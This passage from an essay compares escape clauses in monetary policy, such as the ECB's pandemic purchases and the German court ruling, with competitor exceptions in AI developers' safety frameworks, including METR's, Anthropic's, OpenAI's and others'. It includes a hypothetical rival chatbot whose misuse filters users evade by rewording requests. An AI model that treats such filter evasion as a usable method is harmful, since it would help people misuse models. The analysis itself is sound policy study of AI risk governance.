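Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning on 5 May 2020. Its *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) called the EU court's review "not comprehensible". The German judges wanted evidence that the ECB had weighed the benefits for inflation against the programme's other effects, such as losses for savers, cheaper borrowing for governments, and the survival of firms that would otherwise have failed. They gave the ECB three months to produce a reasoned assessment. Without one, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

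The EU court looked for obvious mistakes, while the German court demanded a record of the ECB's reasoning. Outsiders lacked such a record in the Lehman case. A court can require one without claiming to know more about monetary policy than a central bank does.

The ruling also started a dispute over who had the authority to make such a demand. The ECB (2020) said the same day that it remained committed to its mandate. The EU court replied that it alone could declare an EU institution's acts unlawful, and the president of the European Commission took a similar position, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The ECB then supplied documents through the German central bank, the German parliament accepted them in July, and purchases continued without a break.

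The German judges said their ruling did not cover the pandemic measures. But they had relied partly on the ordinary programme's 33 per cent limit and country shares when they accepted that it did not finance governments. The ECB had loosened both for the pandemic programme six weeks earlier, so the same reasoning would have supported that programme less.

In Halac and Yared's model, inspectors check a claim before anyone acts on it, whereas the German ruling came more than five years after the ordinary programme began. A court that rules so late can improve the record for next time but can do little to stop an unjustified exception.

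### Fixed dates and open-ended judgement

| Measure | End set in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage-ratio relief | 31 March 2021 | Expired on that date |
| Fed programmes backed by the CARES Act | September 2020, later December | Closed by 8 January 2021 after the Treasury refused to extend them |
| The Fed's other emergency programmes | The same | Extended again, with all closed by the end of July 2021 |
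| ECB pandemic purchases | When the ECB judged the crisis phase over, and not before the end of 2020 | Net purchases ended in March 2022 and reinvestment in December 2024 |

American lending would stop on the set dates unless somebody decided to continue it, and for the emergency programmes the Fed and the Treasury both had to agree. The ECB instead promised that its purchases would last at least until a set date, which it later moved to June 2021 and then to March 2022.

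Bond prices depend partly on how much investors expect a central bank to buy in future, so if the ECB had promised to stop buying on a fixed date, it might have immediately lost some of its purchases' calming effect. A fixed date suits an accounting change such as the leverage-ratio relief much better, because banks benefit from the relief only while it lasts.

Even so, the ECB's exit was slow. To avoid an abrupt drop in purchases, it planned to raise buying under its ordinary programme to €40 billion a month in the second quarter of 2022, then reduce it to €30 billion in the third, Malay Mail (2021) reported. It also kept the right to restart pandemic purchases, according to Agence Europe's *Monetary institute sets end of March 2022 as end of PEPP programme*. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the pandemic emergency purchase programme*, it reinvested the proceeds of maturing bonds until the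 end of 2024, first in full and then in part.

The flexibility over country shares also lasted beyond the emergency. In June 2022 Italian borrowing costs jumped because investors expected higher interest rates. In response, the ECB steered reinvested money towards weaker countries, saying that the pandemic had left lasting weaknesses in the euro-area economy. The following month it created a permanent tool for buying the bonds of countries under unjustified market pressure, with conditions on their policies but no preset limit on purchases.

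The German court had warned that the longer a programme lasts and the larger it grows, the harder it is for a central bank to end it without endangering the monetary union. It concluded that the ECB should have to give stronger reasons for continuing as time passed. With an open-ended exception, those who want to end it usually have to make the case, because the original decision stands until somebody reverses it.

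### Did the purchases run too long?

Annual consumer price inflation in the euro area was 4.9 per cent in November 2021 and about 7.4 per cent in March 2022, when the ECB ended its net pandemic purchases. American inflation reached 8.5 per cent that month. The Fed had only just stopped adding to its bond holdings and begun raising interest rates.

Critics argue that both banks were still stimulating economies that no longer needed it. Bond purchases lower long-term interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and spend. The Fed, for example, was still buying mortgage bonds when American house prices were rising by nearly 20 per cent a year. Both banks had said they would finish buying bonds before raising interest rates, so ending purchases late also delayed the rate increases.

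Critics also complain that the Fed's promises held it back when inflation rose. As Labonte reported, the Fed had pledged to keep interest rates near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was consistently at 2 per cent, and to keep buying bonds until it had made "substantial further progress" towards both goals. Inflation well above 2 per cent was therefore not enough to end the support if employment was still low. The Fed had written these conditions for a period when inflation was too weak.

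The central banks replied that they had expected inflation to fall by itself as supply chains recovered and energy prices settled. In December 2021 the ECB's staff forecast inflation of 1.8 per cent for both 2023 and 2024, so tightening quickly might have pushed it below target. Powell conceded in October 2025 that the Fed could have, and perhaps should have, stopped buying assets sooner. But he described the purchases as insurance against a worse outcome and doubted that stopping earlier would have changed the economy's path much.

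Part of this defence is convincing. Energy prices rose everywhere, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed them much higher after the banks had made their plans. The ECB's case is weaker when judged by the purpose of its programme, which was to repair the damage the pandemic had done to the inflation outlook. Böninghausen and colleagues write that forecasts reached and then exceeded their pre-pandemic level later in 2021, and that the ECB reduced its purchases accordingly. The original reason for the programme had then gone, but the ECB did not end it until March 2022.

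This criticism doesn't apply to every exception made in 2020. The Fed bought government and mortgage bonds under its ordinary powers. Its emergency programmes for companies and cities had closed by January 2021, when American inflation was 1.4 per cent, so they can't have ended late in this sense.

### The Fed rewrites its strategy

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a new strategy with no expiry date, mainly in response to problems that predated the pandemic. It had begun reviewing its strategy in 2019 because inflation had mostly fallen short of 2 per cent for a decade, and interest rates had stayed so low that it had little room to cut them in a recession.

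Under the new approach, after a period of inflation below 2 per cent, the Fed would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". If people believed this, they would expect higher inflation after a slump, which would make borrowing cheaper in real terms even with interest rates stuck at zero. The Fed also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, where it had previously spoken of "deviations" in either direction. High employment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates.

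This promise is time-inconsistent in the opposite direction from the one in Barro and Gordon's model. The Fed promised slightly higher inflation later, but once the slump was over it would be tempted to return to 2 per cent at once.

The promise was also loose, because the Fed did not commit itself to a formula for the average or say how many past years counted. If inflation averages 1.5 per cent for four years, either 2.5 per cent for the next four years or 3 per cent for the next two would bring the average back to 2 per cent. Flood and Isard had warned against this kind of vague rule.

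Inflation passed 2 per cent within months, far too fast for the Fed's new strategy to be the main cause. But the strategy may have delayed the response to inflation, because the Fed had based its interest-rate promises on it. In August 2025 the Fed dropped the plan to make up for past shortfalls in inflation and removed the language about shortfalls in employment. Powell said there had been nothing intentional or moderate about the inflation that followed the 2020 change.

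The Fed kept the 2 per cent target in both revisions. But the 2020 strategy had no provision for automatically restoring the earlier approach, and the Fed kept the new one for five years, including more than three after inflation had made its central promise irrelevant. The Fed eventually reconsidered the approach because it reviews its strategy in public roughly every five years.

### Did the central banks keep their credibility?

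The best evidence is what people expect inflation to be many years ahead, after any current shock has passed. Professional forecasters surveyed by the ECB expected long-run inflation of about 1.7 per cent in 2020. Their forecast peaked at 2.2 per cent in late 2022, when actual inflation was above 10 per cent, and had fallen to 2.0 per cent by 2025. Even in 2022, US bond prices implied inflation of less than 3 per cent for the period five to ten years ahead.

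American households' inflation expectations were less steady. In the University of Michigan's survey, long-run expectations stayed close to 3 per cent through the worst of the inflation, rose above 4 per cent in spring 2025, when people were worried about new tariffs, and later fell back. American inflation was still closer to 3 per cent than 2 per cent when the Fed revised its strategy in August 2025.

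On balance, investors and forecasters did not treat the exceptions of 2020 as a sign that the central banks had given up on low inflation. To keep that trust, the Fed raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5 per cent by the middle of 2023, and the ECB raised its main rate from minus 0.5 to 4 per cent. Expectations might have drifted if the banks had refused to raise rates, so we can't tell from the data whether a slow exit from emergency measures is harmless in itself.

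Long-run expectations also measure trust in the inflation target, which was not the rule the central banks bent. Their credibility on the limits they did bend depends on what investors expect in the next crisis. The Fed has bought short-term corporate debt in two crises and longer-term corporate bonds in one. Congress has barred it from reopening the 2020 bond programmes, but investors may expect Congress to change its mind in an emergency, as it did when it passed the CARES Act in March 2020.

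## What do AI developers' frameworks say about loosening requirements when competitors race ahead?

AI developers write their own competitor exceptions, often in a single paragraph or footnote, whereas Congress wrote the Fed's emergency lending power and was able to tighten it after 2008. Small differences in an exception's wording determine who has to prove what before a requirement loosens, and the wording has changed a good deal since 2023.

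### METR's proposal

METR drafted its exception for a developer that has reached the limit in its own framework while others keep scaling (building more capable systems). That developer could also continue scaling if it believed the risks from the others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had already exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to keep testing its models and working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

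In return, the developer had to admit to its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe and that the danger of catastrophe was real and immediate. Few companies would want to put that in writing, because employees might leave and regulators might step in. A developer that only wanted to keep up with competitors would therefore have a reason to look for another way to do so.

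The rest of the clause is loose. The exception depends on what the developer believes about its rivals, and METR did not ask anyone else to check that belief. METR set no limit on how far the developer could go after making the admission, and named no date or event that would end the exception. It also wrote only about continuing to scale, so it is unclear whether a developer could weaken the filters on a model already in public use.

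### Anthropic's first two exceptions

Anthropic adopted its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. Its exception was much narrower than METR's and applied only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state or similar bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI could help with the defence. The company said it might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and that it would present its case to the public as far as possible.

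An ordinary competitor selling a careless product would not have met that description. The exception resembles the one for war under the gold standard, because the emergency would be rare, largely beyond the developer's control and probably visible to governments. But Anthropic did not specify how far it could loosen its requirements or define an extreme emergency, just as Congress had not defined "unusual and exigent circumstances".

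In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's policy included a broader exception in a footnote. It applied if another leading developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that the developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and said it might lower its own required safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

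This was a large change. The reckless actor no longer had to be a rogue state or anything like one, and the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Under the first version, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because its AI could help stop that actor, but under the second it was enough that the harm would happen anyway. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to consult governments, and now promised only to lobby one.

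The changelog in Anthropic's current policy describes eleven notable changes from October 2024 but not the footnote, so anyone who relied on the changelog could easily have missed it. The same document describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fits the main text of the 2024 version but not its footnote, so the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had never been quite unconditional.

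In Obstfeld's model, workers know about the escape clause and allow for it when they bargain. Employees and rival companies who knew only Anthropic's main promise could not allow for its exception, and may have relied on a stricter rule than the company had adopted.

### Anthropic reverses the default

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it promises to take regardless of its competitors from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the more demanding set alone. It made the change because it thought one developer's restraint would achieve little if others carried on.

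An appendix to the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", lists situations in which Anthropic will do more. The policy's latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still in force in mid-November, when Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found nothing newer on the company's policy page than an August risk report.

A competitor exception starts with a strict rule and loosens it when rivals are careless. Appendix A starts with a looser rule and tightens it in three situations:

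| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence about the competitors | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as needed |
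| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that the competitor uses it | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model in January, a careful rival expects one in March and a careless rival expects one in April. The first promise does not apply because others are close behind, and the second does not apply because one of them is careless. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay, even though nobody else has built such a model yet. If the careless rival dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one.

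A commentary on the February rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic for no longer committing to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. As Appendix A is worded, the commitment is even weaker, because it can lapse if a competitor will soon build a comparable model, so Anthropic could be the first to release one.

Anthropic can do more than the appendix promises. The company added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix. The statement in version 3.4 describes an intention, and outsiders could not show that Anthropic had failed to act on it.

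The change also reverses what happens when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under an ordinary competitor exception, the developer should keep its safeguards because it can't show that the trigger has occurred, but under Appendix A it has no duty to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. This will probably be the usual case, because AI companies closely guard the details of their unreleased models. The first promise is also easier to end than to bring into force, since it takes effect only with clear evidence of a lead but ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant one.

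Anthropic defends the appendix as a way to avoid an accidental race to the bottom. If careful developers can show each other that they are careful, each has less reason to weaken its safeguards. The second promise rewards this openness, since a rival that proves its safeguards are strong can oblige Anthropic to match them. But the reward disappears if a single competitor refuses to take part.

### What counts as "highly capable"

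The first two promises apply only to models that Anthropic considers highly capable, a term it defines solely by the ability to automate AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

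Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if improvements in computing power and algorithms together normally yield a ninefold increase each year, doubling the rate would yield an 81-fold increase in a year.

Zinner describes how hard this has been to judge. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

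Then, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend rather than that particular model.

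The determination makes Appendix A more relevant, since the first promise covers models that Anthropic is about to build as well as those it has. But Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasts behind the determination are largely private, so outsiders would struggle to judge which promise applied.

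Anthropic has also revised this threshold twice since February. The July version clarifies that the company would not consider it crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration and has found that hard to define, which is a reasonable explanation. Still, each revision also changes when the promises about competitors begin to apply, even though the wording of Appendix A stays the same.

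### Marginal risk in Anthropic's reports

Outside the appendix, Anthropic can also rely on its competitors' behaviour in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. These reports explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The explanation may include an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to that already posed by competitors' models.

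If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and uses this argument, it must also describe what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The last requirement resembles METR's proposal, except that METR wanted the developer to exhaust such efforts first, while Anthropic only has to report what it did.

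The admission is also milder. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk, but it does not have to announce that it has invoked an exception, because formally none exists. Readers have to find the argument in a long report, possibly months after the decision.

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. When marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve explicitly. The policy has no test for what counts as a major role, and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the same officer.

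On paper, the Trust has less power over a permanent change to the rule than over a single decision under it, which creates an odd incentive. The executives need the Trust's approval to go ahead on a marginal-risk argument. To amend the policy so that they no longer need that approval, they must get the board's approval but only have to consult the Trust.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk section

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a competitor exception in the ordinary sense, with more conditions than either of Anthropic's early versions. It applies to models with High or Critical capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical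 models need them during development as well.

The exception in section 4.3 applies if another leading developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has occurred, so a forecast that a rival is about to cross a threshold is not enough, though it would have been for Anthropic in October 2024. OpenAI's wording covers both public models and those a rival uses only internally. Its staff could test a public model directly, but confirming the same thing about an internal one would be much harder.

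OpenAI may then adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

The last condition sets a floor, which METR's and Anthropic's exceptions lack, but that floor may be very low. If a rival's filters stopped 20 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99 per cent, the condition, taken alone, would let OpenAI drop to 21 per cent. If every developer followed it, none would fall below the most careless one, but they could all lower their safeguards to just above that level.

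Most of the protection therefore has to come from the requirement not to "meaningfully" increase overall risk. That term has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI judges whether it meets the requirement without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Several developers could each judge their own contribution too small to matter.

The public acknowledgement is also easier to make than METR's. OpenAI would have to announce that it was adjusting its safeguards, whereas METR's developer would have to call its own work unsafe. OpenAI does not have to try other remedies first or notify any government, and the exception has no expiry date. OpenAI's exception is stricter in one respect, because it requires telling the public, while METR's required telling only employees, directors and state authorities.

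OpenAI did not name a separate decision-maker for the exception, so its usual procedure presumably applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The executives appoint the advisory group and can act without it, since OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster".

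As written, the exception also covers Critical models, for which OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be good enough. A careless rival could therefore give OpenAI a reason to relax that promise too. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any, so it may never apply this wording to one.

### The same argument without the exception

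OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking section 4.3. As part of its normal work under section 4.2, the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Among other factors, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

Suppose the group would normally want filters that withstand a month of expert attack. With a rival's unprotected model already on the market, it decides that a week is enough. OpenAI could describe this either as lowering the requirement or as an ordinary judgement about what the requirement means. The three conditions of section 4.3 would apply only in the first case.

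OpenAI might answer that any honest risk assessment includes baseline risk, and that section 4.3 covers explicit reductions in requirements. That is a fair reading, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, subject to redactions, so a careful reader might spot an argument based on baseline risk. But that argument would not be labeled as a formal invocation of section 4.3 would be, and the company would face milder consequences for using it.

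The table compares the provisions that allow a developer to go ahead with weaker protection. The row for Anthropic in 2026 covers its marginal-risk argument rather than Appendix A, which only adds promises.

| Provision | Trigger | Standard of proof | Limit on loosening | Disclosure | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky and other remedies have failed | The developer's belief | None | To employees, the board and state authorities | Not specified |
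| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause catastrophe | Not specified | None | Public case as far as possible | Anthropic, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Not specified | None | Acknowledgement of overall risk | Not specified in the footnote |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk across the industry is high and the company relies on marginal risk | Reasoning in a risk report | No fixed floor | Four topics in the report | Chief executive and policy officer, plus the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role |
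| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and more protection than the rival | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Chief executive or delegate, subject to reversal by the board |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer with similarly dangerous models adopts them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This is broader than OpenAI's exception, since Google listed no conditions for leaving the safeguards out and did not promise to announce it if it did.

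Other developers define their capability thresholds relative to what is already available. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning one that people could not achieve with existing tools and resources. In its framework of the same month, Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools and information, including open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Amazon also set its threshold for biological and similar weapons that month, at material help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide.

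None of these is an escape clause, because the developer never sets a rule aside. But a rival's release can have much the same effect by changing what counts as dangerous. If a freely available model already helps novices make a pathogen, a new model with the same ability may add little to what existing tools provide and so fall below the threshold. Its developer would then not need special safeguards under that part of its framework.

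OpenAI avoided this problem in its biological threshold by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, although it acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic similarly suggests comparing its threshold for new biological weapons with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous after rivals release similar ones, and a developer that wants to relax its safeguards has to argue for it openly or use its ordinary judgement to do so.

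xAI, which makes the Grok models, took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It set a numerical limit for release, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. The limit itself does not depend on what other companies' models do.

### A rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a company releases a chatbot to the public that can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen, and users can get past its filters by simply rewording their requests. A second developer is ready to release an equally capable model whose filters have withstood weeks of expert attack. Those filters also block some legitimate researchers, and the second developer would like to relax them.

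METR's exception would do little to help the developer. The developer would first have to press for regulation, exhaust its other options, and admit that training a more powerful model was unsafe. It could then train that model, but the clause does not mention relaxing the filters on an existing one. Anthropic's 2023 exception would apply only if the release threatened imminent global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would have to consult governments before acting.

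The October 2024 footnote fits this case almost exactly, because the rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have argued that its own model would add little to the danger and then lowered its safeguards, with no stated minimum, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and lobbied for regulation.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic has promised more in this case. The first two promises in Appendix A do not apply, because helping a novice make a weapon does not make a model "highly capable" in the company's sense. The third does not apply, because the rival's safeguards are worse. But a separate part of the policy commits Anthropic to keep or improve its existing protections against this kind of misuse, including its filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. Anthropic may change the details, but the measures must remain at least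 as robust, even if a rival is careless.

The rules differ if the chatbot could replace one of the few hundred experts able to help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models against well-resourced attackers, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. If it could not meet the standard it recommends, it could still release its model and cite the rival's model in its risk report. The board and the Trust would have to approve if the rival's model played a major role in the argument for release.

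OpenAI could relax its filters in the original case, but its staff would first have to test the rival's chatbot and confirm that its filters fail. They would then have to ask how many people could misuse OpenAI's model who could not already misuse the rival's. If almost nobody could, the first condition looks easy to meet, at least while the rival's chatbot stays online and unprotected.

That could change within days. If the rival repaired its filters, the third condition would partly reverse the loosening, because OpenAI would have to tighten its own filters again to remain more protective. If the rival withdrew the chatbot altogether, OpenAI's model could become the easiest one to misuse, and the section has no explicit instruction for that situation. The maker of a model with downloadable weights can't recall the copies, so the added danger from such a model might be permanent.

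OpenAI would also have to share evidence that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's. The most convincing evidence would be a demonstration of how easily the rival's filters fail, but that would also direct potential attackers to the rival's model. OpenAI could give the details to a government or an independent tester and publish only the result, but section 4.3 does not require it to involve any such party.

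Under the February 2025 wording of its framework, Google could decline to apply its protections on the grounds that a rival had not adopted similar ones. Under the thresholds of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a developer releasing after the rival might conclude that its model added too little to what was already public to meet the threshold. It could then release the model with weaker filters without having to announce an exception.

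## Is a competitor's advance the same kind of event as an economic shock?

For the developer in that example that wants to relax its filters, a rival's careless release is much like a jump in the price of oil. The developer didn't cause it, couldn't have prevented it and may not have foreseen it. The release also changes what the rule achieves. Strong filters protect the public while nobody else offers the same dangerous help, but once a rival does, they may do little except block legitimate researchers. In the worked example, a central bank that holds inflation at zero through a slump does about twice as much harm as one that responds. A developer that keeps a restriction after it has stopped working seems to make the same mistake.

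The economists' examples support the comparison. Flood and Isard counted "horizon-expanding inventions" among the events too rare to write into a rule, and a rival's breakthrough in AI could be one. The gold standard's exception was for war, which rivals also cause, so an escape clause can help even when the shock comes from a rival.

But in the models, the policymaker can't make the shock more likely. The main dispute is whether AI developers can make a competitor's advance more likely.

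### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic rewrote its policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also expects that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. By this reasoning, a lone pause would leave the danger in place, with one fewer developer working to reduce it.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a definition of this kind of problem by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each party believes that not cooperating is in its own interest.

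The small gaps between developers make the argument more plausible. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that American companies are close to one another and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that paused for a year could easily fall behind its competitors.

A shorter pause is a smaller sacrifice but may achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, during which its other research continued. In Lifland's model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Keeping this up throughout the period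 of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The effect of acting alone therefore depends on what a developer holds back, but Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, which no single company can provide.

The main objection is that Anthropic's argument treats its rivals' speed as fixed. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence pushes others to race. If that is right, a pause by a leading developer would take some pressure off the others, and they would advance more slowly than Anthropic fears. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a broader complaint in September 2026. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that companies describe themselves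 as locked in a race to make AI more powerful, which further amplifies the risks.

Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about itself. As Lawfare points out, each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, and outsiders can't tell from the argument which one is.

Amodei answers that a leading company can also get its rivals to behave better. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but also works to some extent for others. This is some evidence that safety practices spread, but it comes from the head of the company that benefits from the theory. It also concerns practices that a rival can copy without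 giving up its competitive position, as it would by slowing down.

Nobody has good evidence of how strongly one developer's speed affects another's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused parts of its development for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That pause and Anthropic's were both too short to show whether rivals would have slowed down in response.

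Even if Anthropic is right about pausing, its argument gives much less support to weakening the filters on a model already in use. A developer with strict filters may lose some customers, but it can keep training new models and studying their safety.

### When rivals respond to one another's rules

A rival may well behave differently because another developer's framework contains a competitor exception, whereas the price of oil doesn't depend on what a central bank has written about oil shocks. In the race experiment described earlier, participants responded to their opponent's last move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that a model with only a few such conditional strategies could reproduce the pattern.

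An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a competitor exception. Two developers each decide whether to keep or loosen their safeguards. The table shows one developer's benefit, which depends on what the other does. A developer that breaks its own rule loses 4, for example because staff leave and the public trusts it less.

| What the developer does | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival loosens |
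|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 10 | 2 |
| Loosens, with no rule | 12 | 5 |
| Loosens, against a rigid rule | 8 | 1 |
| Loosens, under a rule with a competitor exception | 8 | 5 |

With no rule, each developer does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever the other does, so both loosen and get 5 instead of the 10 they would get if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. With a rigid rule, each does better by keeping its safeguards, and both get 10. But a developer with a rigid rule gets only 2 if its rival has no rule and loosens, which is the situation Anthropic worries about.

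A competitor exception removes the penalty for a developer whose rival has already loosened its safeguards. Each developer then does best by matching its rival. It gets 10 rather than 8 for keeping its safeguards if the rival keeps them, and 5 rather than 2 for loosening if the rival loosens. It is therefore stable for both to keep their safeguards or for both to loosen them, and, as in Obstfeld's model, expectations can determine which happens. The bad outcome is also hard to leave, since a developer that restored its safeguards alone would drop from 5 to 2.

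The best argument for the exception comes from the same table. A rival with no rule of its own gains by loosening if the developer's rule is rigid, because it gets 12 instead of 10. But it ends up with only 5 if the developer will follow, so it has a reason to stay careful. A central bank can't deter an oil shock this way. The threat works only if the rival expects the response and minds it, and a rival that thinks a few months' lead will settle the race may loosen anyway.

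Cooperation is also possible but fragile in more detailed models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results of a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms may race for ever, but a high enough risk rules this out, because each firm has too much to lose. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

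A mistake alone can move developers from the good outcome to the bad one. In the table, a developer does better by loosening once it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to have loosened, so it could invoke the exception while believing that its rival was probably still careful. The rival would then see a real loosening and have a reason to follow.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of four developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter. Over two years, that gives 32 chances for a false alarm. The probability of none is 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent, so the probability of at least one is about 81 per cent. For a single developer over the same period, it would be 34 per cent.

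In practice, false alarms would probably not be independent, because developers hear the same rumours and read the same test results. If all four always made the same mistakes together, the probability would fall back to 34 per cent, but all four would loosen at once.

### Competition outlasts a crisis

People can tolerate an exception to a monetary rule if they expect the emergency to end and the rule to return, as they could in wartime under the gold standard. Competition between AI developers has no end in sight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If the trigger is only that a rival is close behind, developers could invoke the exception now and never have to stop.

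More competitors may make this worse. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

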